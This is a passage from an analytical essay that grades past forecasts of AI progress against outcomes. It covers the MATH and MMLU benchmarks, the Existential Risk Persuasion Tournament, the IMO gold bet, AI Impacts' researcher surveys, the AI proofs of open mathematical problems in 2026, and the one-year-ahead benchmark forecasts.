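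Minerva also attempted each problem many times, and the team took the most common final answer. This majority voting works because wrong attempts tend to be spread across many different answers. If a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote over a few hundred attempts will almost always pick the right answer. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the vote will almost always pick that one, so voting can't fix a mistake that a model makes consistently.

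Google tested a smaller version of Minerva too, which makes it possible to separate some of these effects. The approximate scores on MATH were:

| Version of Minerva | One attempt per problem | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 62 billion parameters | 28% | 43% |
| 540 billion parameters | 34% | 50.3% |

The smaller version, with a single attempt, scored 28%, more than twice the Hypermind forecast of 12.7% and above the 20% that forecasters had thought extremely unlikely. The forecast would have been too low even without voting and the largest model, which together added about 22 points. Both versions used extra mathematical text, written-out reasoning and a far larger model than the one that set the old record, and these raised the score from 6.9% to 28%.

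*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the Minerva paper, reports that extra training on MATH's own practice problems improved PaLM but not Minerva. Minerva's broad mathematical training had apparently already taught it what those problems could teach. The improvement also extended beyond MATH, as Minerva scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, where the national average in 2021 was 57%.

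A forecaster in August 2021 could have foreseen the larger model and the extra text. The old record of 6.9% was set by a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had already built GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Scientific papers were freely available for any company to train on. The forecaster would have found it much harder to foresee how well written-out reasoning and voting would work. By the spring of 2022, however, researchers had published strong results with both methods on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score there by about 40 points. Someone revising a forecast in May 2022 therefore had good reason to raise it sharply.

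Forecasters in 2021 could also have looked at the history of other benchmarks. Scores often rise fast just after a benchmark comes out, because few people have yet tried to do well on it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Such cases were a reason to assign much more probability to a high score on MATH, though they would not have justified a median forecast of 50%.

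### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

After the first year's results, Steinhardt published his own forecast on 17 July 2022, giving probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores by 30 June 2023. He based these on an hour-long exercise with his research group. He also published his reasoning, so readers can check his reasons as well as his predictions.

To forecast progress on MATH, the group listed improvements that could still be made to Minerva, such as a better method than majority voting or more training on mathematical text, and guessed how much each would add. It expected a total gain of about 21 points, to 71%, if a large company tried. The group also looked at the historical trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, a pace that would bring it to 85% after another year. Because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an initial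 rush, the group assumed 60% of the old pace and again got 71%.

Steinhardt also allowed for the possibility that nobody would publish anything better. He counted six major language-model papers since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random, the chance of a year without one is

$$e^{-1.7}\approx 0.18$$

He put the chance of a year without a major paper on mathematics at 33%. He combined the two estimates, allowed for the chance that a new model's developers would not test it on MATH, and settled on about a 12% chance of no significant progress.

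These estimates gave him a median of 71%. He raised it to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%.

For MMLU, he noticed that the two best models had different strengths. Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, and Chinchilla, which held the overall record of 67.5%, scored 54.9% on them. A model with Minerva's skill in those subjects and Chinchilla's in the other 38 would gain

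$$(75.0-54.9)\times\frac{19}{57}=6.7\text{ points}$$

and reach 74.2% without any new idea. He added an allowance for further progress and put his median at 82%. Hypermind's medians at the time were only 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. The MMLU median was lower than what the two existing models could achieve in combination, and Steinhardt wrote publicly that it seemed too low.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with extra training on mathematical problems. GPT-4 itself scored 86.4% on MMLU, at his 66th percentile. Hypermind's forecasters had another month before their deadline and could read his earlier post, but the MMLU result was still far outside their distribution. One of them later suggested that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, and that seeing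 the current record displayed had lowered their estimates. The forecasters did better on MATH, where their fairly narrow range contained the result.

Steinhardt's reasoning on MATH was partly right. He had expected gains from model size, a better balance between size and training data, and better reasoning. He had forgotten that new models are usually trained on more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. He later put the year's gain at 18 points (it was 19.3 by the published figures), with 5 from GPT-4's size, 4 from the better balance, 2 from more data overall and 8 from training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions, minus 1 for having less mathematical text than Minerva. These attributions are guesses, because OpenAI had published little about how it built GPT-4.

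His percentile also depended on a contest rule. The team that scored 69.6% with majority voting had a better method, which added about 10 points, but that method used data the contest did not allow. The higher score would have been around his 70th percentile instead of his 41st. Another argument over the rules followed within weeks, when a paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could run code. Some forecasters thought that this should count. Others replied that the problems come from contests that ban calculators, and that a program can solve many of them by trying every possible answer.

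### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt also compared his forecasts with those from the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone, then debated the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group for a second debate, and everyone submitted forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this and were rewarded for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

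*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* warns that the tournament had few AI specialists. On one question about artificial general intelligence, only five of them gave forecasts, compared with about 30 superforecasters. One or two people with unusual views could move the experts' median a long way.

Discussion made some forecasts more accurate and others less accurate. In the first round, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%, mainly because they had missed Minerva, which came out close to the deadline. They raised it later, and one participant cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. On the cost of the most expensive AI training run, the experts initially gave much higher figures than the superforecasters, then lowered them to a similar level. Some participants had argued that costs had been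 stable at around \$10 million for years and that big companies were cutting back. The two groups' final forecasts for 2030 were only about \$100 million to \$180 million. Cotra, writing in 2023, expected the largest run to pass \$1 billion by 2025.

### Steinhardt's ranking and later results

In 2023 Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly tied for first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind. He acknowledged that two results were too few to show that he or Metaculus was well calibrated. He and Metaculus were close partly because he had moved his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus median. He was also judging a contest that he had commissioned and entered.

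The XPT groups were harder to place because the tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023. Steinhardt used Metaculus's 2023 forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the result. If a group was well calibrated, there should be about a 5% chance of a result above its 95th percentile. By Metaculus's estimate the chances were much higher:

| Forecaster | Chance of exceeding the 95th percentile on MATH | The same on MMLU |
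|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 7% | not given |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

The experts gave narrower ranges than the superforecasters, so they did better by expecting more progress rather than by hedging more. Their median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, close to Steinhardt's 80.7%. Steinhardt gave more weight to very high scores, with a 95th percentile of 97.5% compared with the experts' 95%.

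Matthew Barnett's 2021 Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, only just inside the experts' range. Their median forecast was 80%. In log-odds, MATH scores rose about twice as far between June 2022 and January 2025 as that median implied.

The main MATH forecasts for each date were:

| Date | Hypermind, August 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Best score |
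|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 83% | not resolved |
| January 2025 | | | 94.8% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | not resolved |

Even the Metaculus crowd, which ranked first in Steinhardt's comparison, forecast too low for 2025. Almost six months before the June 2025 forecast date, the record was already well above the crowd's median forecast for June. The last two rounds have no official grades. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), the question that used Steinhardt's dates, closed in June 2025 and was still unresolved that October.

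The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers' own grading, is the best check on the ranking of the two XPT groups. It reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. QuALITY, the only one not introduced above, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
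|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Steinhardt was right to put the experts above the superforecasters, but both groups' forecasts were too low. Suppose the benchmark figures are the probabilities they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures should then average about 50% over many questions, and the MATH and MMLU results fell at roughly the superforecasters' 91st and 93rd percentiles. These were bad misses, but slightly less extreme than the results beyond the 95th percentile that Steinhardt had feared.

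Hypermind's last place is less certain because it depends on one miss, on MMLU in 2023. There is also little evidence about researchers in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the second year machine-learning researchers became better calibrated while superforecasters' predictions stayed too low. But those researchers were Steinhardt, who made two forecasts, and the small group of AI experts in the XPT. Steinhardt suggested that researchers appeared to improve because those who choose to register forecasts are probably better at it than those who don't, and because people think harder about a written forecast with a reward than about a casual remark. One person who entered both contests had skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's result.

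### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with six problems over two days. Contestants have to write full proofs, so guessing the final answer earns few points. In 2022 the XPT's experts expected AI to win a gold medal in 2030 and its superforecasters expected 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*.

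Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet scored well enough for gold. Two systems did so that July, one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, which announced its result a few days after OpenAI. OpenAI tested an experimental language model under the rules for human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, according to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI stressed its model was not built specially for the Olympiad.

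The XPT forecasts can be scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, whether AI would win gold by 2025. The Brier scores are

$$(1-0.086)^2=0.835\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-0.023)^2=0.955$$

for the experts and the superforecasters respectively. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1. The log scores, 2.45 and 3.77, are further apart and better reflect the fact that the experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability.

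Grading the forecasts for 2025 makes neither group look good, since both were wrong about that year. Also grading the forecasts for earlier years, when AI won no gold and low probabilities were right, would change almost nothing. Neither group can have given a higher chance to gold by 2024 than to gold by 2025, so the experts' penalty for any earlier year would be at most 0.086², or 0.007.

Before the XPT, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, had recorded forecasts of whether AI would reach Olympiad gold by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano published in early 2022, sets out the terms of their bet. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad would be able to win gold in it. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano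 later treated as exactly 16%.

They chose the question because they disagreed about how AI progress happens. Christiano expected it to be fairly smooth, and Yudkowsky expected more surprises. They proposed to settle it in bits, a unit that measures how much an outcome favours one forecaster over another:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13$$

Yudkowsky would earn one bit if AI won gold, and Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit if it didn't. One bit means that an observer who had trusted both men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano at first endorsed this reading but then backed away from it, because neither of them had thought about the question for long.

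Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to about 50%. But he had never worked on automated mathematics, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in the field. An area with so little investment can improve suddenly even if AI progress is smooth overall, so he considered the bet a weak test of the larger disagreement.

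His forecast was also less confident than it might look. He gave an AI system only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in a contest. He gave gold a higher chance because a system would get four attempts, gold sometimes requires solving only four of the six problems, and an easy set of problems could suit a machine. He gave bronze or silver about a 20% chance, and Google DeepMind reached the silver standard in July 2024. Much of the discussion in 2022 was about programs that write proofs in a formal computer language or solve geometry by brute calculation. OpenAI won gold with a language model that wrote in prose, so even people who gave gold a higher chance than he did had often been thinking of a different kind of system.

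Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him. One person who replied to his post thought that most people working on deep learning would give a probability well above 16%. The XPT's estimate a few months later was 8.6%, close to Christiano's, but it came from a small group.

The crowd on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, was much more optimistic. One early trader reported pushing the price for an Olympiad gold by 2025 down from 58% to 40%, believing the bet was a bargain. At 40% the Brier score is 0.36, compared with 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. This is only one question, and traders had little reason to correct the price when they would have to wait more than three years to be paid. Christiano also disputed the wording on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, arguing that the system had to exist before the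 2025 contest, not just by the end of that year. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano agreed.

### Accuracy across all 38 resolved questions

The experts' lead on AI did not hold across the tournament as a whole. By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes, and they covered nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate technology as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

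Climate technology helps to explain the tie. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted \$4.50 and experts \$3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from specialists' general optimism about the technology they study.

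Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The AI benchmarks don't fit either description. The no-change rule would have predicted a MATH record of 50.3% in 2024, and extending the trend Steinhardt calculated in percentage points would have put the record above 100% before the end of 2023. The general success of simple rules is a reason to include them in any comparison, but it doesn't imply that they will beat experts on AI.

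Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend. A median removes errors that differ from person to person but not an error that most people share, and on MATH and the Olympiad most people erred in the same direction.

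The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on the risk of human extinction to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero, so accuracy gave little reason to trust one group's views over the other's.

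This evidence is weaker than it seems, because accuracy scores based on 38 questions, many of them on unrelated subjects, contain a lot of luck, which pushes any correlation towards zero. A real connection between skill and views on risk could have gone undetected. The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

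## Surveys of AI researchers and the date for solving open mathematical problems

Steinhardt found hardly any registered predictions by machine-learning researchers, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has collected them through her Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which she ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts published the last round in September 2026. According to its *FAQ*, the questions have stayed almost identical, so readers can compare the rounds.

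The survey's least accurate forecast was about mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem. AI systems solved several such problems in 2026.

### How three answers become a date

Grace's team surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2022 round drew 738 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which added three conferences and a journal. The team paid respondents \$50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those the team reached.

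The survey team checked for bias by comparing 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The results therefore overrepresent academics and underrepresent the people who build the leading models.

Each respondent judged four of 39 tasks, so each task drew around 250 answers. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI system to do it within a year if it chose to. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years.

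Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's pairs. Its cumulative form gives the chance that the task is feasible within $t$ years:

$$F_i(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)}\int_0^{t/\theta_i}u^{k_i-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

Here $k_i$ sets the shape of person $i$'s curve and $\theta_i$ stretches it over time. Take someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years for the three probabilities. A gamma curve with $k=1.5$ and $\theta=16.9$ years reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53, which is a close fit. The team then averaged everyone's curves:

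$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%. It may differ from the middle respondent's date, although people often call it the researchers' median.

A curve with two adjustable parameters can't always match a respondent's three answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. But the overall result hardly changed when he used curves that pass through all three points.

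### How wording moves the answer

The wording of the question affects the predicted date far more than the choice of curve fitted to the answers. In 2023, respondents predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named a year for each fixed probability, but 34 years away when they gave a probability for each fixed year.

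Adamczewski's table of the raw answers shows the effect. Researchers gave a median of 20 years when asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%, but when asked for the chance after a given number of years, their median answer was 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

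A second change of wording produces a much larger gap. Some respondents predicted when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, while others predicted this for every task. The combined dates were 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The occupation question comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made people think harder about physical work. Some may also have predicted when employers would replace workers, although the survey told them to ignore that.

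Adamczewski combined the two questions, took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and got 2073. The wording of the question or the averaging method can therefore move the survey's date by decades.

### A 13-year shift in 14 months

| Forecast | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
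| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 13-year shift reflects a real change in researchers' views, because the 2022 and 2023 rounds used the same mix of questions, and the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the wider 2023 sample gave much the same answers as everyone else. Even the longer forecast from the two 2023 question framings was 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 forecast.

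Researchers changed their forecasts for specific tasks much less than their forecast for machines that could do everything. Of the 32 tasks in both survey rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average task moved one year earlier. The expected wait for machines that could do everything shrank by more than a third, from about 38 years to 24. If every wait had shrunk in the same proportion, a task expected in 2032 would have moved to about 2029. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general expectations for AI more than their view of what it would do next.

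The forecast did not change in the six years before that, even though OpenAI built GPT-3 in that period, until a product made the progress obvious. Its earlier stability was therefore not evidence that researchers knew the date. Since the average long-range forecast can move 13 years earlier in 14 months, it is better evidence of what researchers currently think than of when anything will happen.

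### Grading the milestones

The individual tasks are easier to grade because many describe something a person could watch an AI system do. Six of the tasks now look feasible.

| Task | 50% date in the 2023 round | When AI could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | by 2028 | by March 2026 |
| Download and fine-tune an open language model | by 2028 | by March 2026 |
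| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | by 2033 | by June 2026 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | by 2033 | by autumn 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 | 2026, disputed |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | 2026 |

The dates for the first four outcomes are inferred from harder or similar work. The web browser and C compiler that AI agents had built by March 2026 are much bigger projects than a payment site. Fine-tuning an existing model takes a skilled person a few hours, which is well within Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Claude Mythos could find and exploit security weaknesses by June, and models had been fixing real bugs in SWE-bench for years. An AI system that can win Olympiad gold and settle open problems should also do well at the Putnam. These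 are the latest dates for each outcome, and the survey's definition of "feasible" would allow a grader to make each one up to a year earlier.

The dispute over publishable theorems arises because the full wording requires the system to work autonomously and also come up with the theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of them came from a single prompt. That is close to autonomous, but a strict grader would still leave the question open because proving a conjecture that somebody else posed is only half of the task.

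Researchers in the 2023 round also predicted that AI would be able to carry out a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference by 2042. This forecast is harder to assess, because models were still weak at work that requires judgement in METR's November tests.

All six forecasts in the table were too late or are heading that way, but their 50% dates are still in the future, so grading them this early could only show that they were too late. There is little evidence of forecasts being too early. In 2016 researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2025. Machines could not, but events given a 10% chance usually don't happen. The 11 tasks whose dates moved later in 2023 are another hint, since respondents in that round evidently thought the earlier forecasts were too optimistic. One of these tasks was working out the physical laws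 of a virtual world, which the 2023 round put 12 years away. House wiring, at 17 years, is a physical job, and recent progress in language models doesn't suggest that 2040 is too late for it.

### What the forecasts of open problems asked

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers \$1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Several forecasts mention these problems, but the forecasts do not all describe the same event.

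In the AI Impacts survey, AI researchers estimate when an AI system, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". In the 2023 round, the forecast was 2050, 27 years away. In the 2024 round, which had over 1,000 respondents, the forecast date was about four years later.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, considered an easier milestone, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as AI solving, or substantially assisting in solving, a Millennium problem by 2040. The median expert put the chance at 60%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put it at 81% or above and a quarter at 30% or below.

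The institute asked again in 2026, after AI had solved one Millennium problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### What AI solved in 2026

In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams calls the first somewhat famous problem solved by one. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In October it released its large batch of results. Williams counts 706 significant ones, while the Quanta report that Torres summarises has 377. OpenAI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well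 defined. That is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes, which was joint work with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude. The hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns where a function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

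Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, then accepted the proof.

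The Riemann proof clearly meets the LEAP wording, which requires only substantial assistance from AI. It fits the AI Impacts wording badly, because the work took months of repeated guidance from an expert. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证。* (2026) relays Alpöge's account that he pointed out the direction and Claude proposed the key chain of steps.

The October results fit the survey's wording better. Most of them needed only one prompt, and Todd describes them as covering hundreds of important open problems. Navier–Stokes is one of the survey's examples, so it would clearly qualify if OpenAI's system worked on it without help. A lenient grader could count the unit distance conjecture in May. All of these readings put the event in 2026.

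The solution would be dated later only if it counted once the Clay institute had paid the prize. According to Huxiu, the institute requires formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not pay before late 2028. That would still be about 25 years before the survey's date.

### How bad the miss was

The distance between 2054 and 2026 exaggerates the error a little, because a 50% date so far away still leaves some chance of an early result. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 50% after $m$ years, the chance within $t$ years is

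$$1-2^{-t/m}$$

This only roughly approximates the survey's real curve, but it works well for the early years of the forecast about every task. With $m=24$ it gives 11% by 2027 and 21% by 2031, compared with the survey's 10% and 20%. For the open problem, it gives about 8% by November 2026 for the 2023 round and 4% to 5% for the 2024 round.

On the same assumption, LEAP's 60% by 2040 implies about 9% by the end of 2026, with roughly 15% for the more optimistic quarter of experts and 3% for the more sceptical quarter. The panel did better than the survey, partly because its question was worded in a way that was easier to satisfy. The superforecasters' 10% needs no conversion because their question covered only the rest of 2026. The Riemann proof gives them a Brier score of 0.81.

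Few others predicted this progress in mathematics. Prediction markets had put low odds on the Riemann hypothesis being solved. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of it might come in 2050. Todd, who was more optimistic than most LEAP members, gave only a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

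### Why the dates were so late

Todd explains that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. Respondents to the 2023 survey also expected a large gap. They predicted that AI would succeed at the Putnam, whose problems all have known solutions, within ten years, but would take 22 years to produce publishable theorems and 27 to solve an open problem. They therefore expected at least 17 years between the Putnam and the open problem.

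The actual gap between competition problems and open problems was about a year. AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025, resolved the unit distance conjecture ten months later and solved Navier–Stokes four months after that. Most of the respondents' 24-year error came from the longer gap they expected between the Putnam and the open problem. If they had placed the open problem a year after the Putnam, their date would have been 2034 at the latest, and the error would have been eight years or less.

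In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. He may turn out to be right, but one number theorist told Quanta that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which suggests that it came partly from combining a huge amount of existing work. The written version runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Williams thinks it is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet how many new ideas it contains. Whether the proof depended more on new ideas or on existing ones, forecasters misjudged how soon AI systems would produce it.

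Faster AI progress explains less of the gap. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. As a rough guide to how much this could matter, METR's time horizons have recently grown about 2.1 times as fast on a log scale as they did before 2024. At that rate, a 30-year wait would shrink to 14 years, moving the predicted date from 2054 to about 2039. METR measures mostly software work, and progress in mathematics may have sped up more, but it would have had to be about 15 times faster than researchers assumed to explain the whole gap.

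In the 2023 round, most researchers said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. Yet in the following round, the predicted date for solving an open mathematical problem moved later.

Respondents may not have thought very hard about their answers. Sixteen minutes is little time to give dozens of dates and probabilities. In the 2023 round, the combined forecasts were that machines would do every task better than people by 2047 but would not solve an open mathematical problem until 2050. A more careful group would probably have avoided this contradiction. Different random samples answered the two questions, so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the samples were large enough that their average answers should be consistent. Grace herself advises readers to treat the answers as "rough estimates".

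Carelessness should make answers noisy, though, and it is not obvious why carelessness would make them late. Forecasters who spent much longer on their answers than Grace's respondents had the same problem. The XPT's participants badly underestimated the chance of Olympiad gold, and LEAP's superforecasters gave AI only a 10% chance of solving a second Millennium problem when it had already solved the first.

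## One-year-ahead forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Not every crowd has underestimated AI progress. Around the start of 2025, the 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of that year. On two of the five, their median was almost exactly right. Epoch AI published the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
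|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so a system that beats the expert scores above 1. OSWorld has more than 360 simple tasks on an ordinary computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them, almost the same share as the best AI system at the end of 2025.

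The respondents were mostly junior people in AI with unusual views. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and another 40% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasters' median prediction was off by 10 points on average, while predicting no change would have been off by 40. Some of the median predictions were too high and others too low, but on average they were about 7 points too low.

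Nearly two in five respondents also gave 80% intervals. On average over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, with a low of 70% on Cybench and a high of 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This is a big improvement on the first year of Steinhardt's contest, when both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, but it rests on five correlated results from a single year. The same respondents did less well on AI companies' revenue, which they underestimated, and on public concern about AI, which they overestimated.

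Some of the results are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Epoch AI first put the OSWorld result at 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%.

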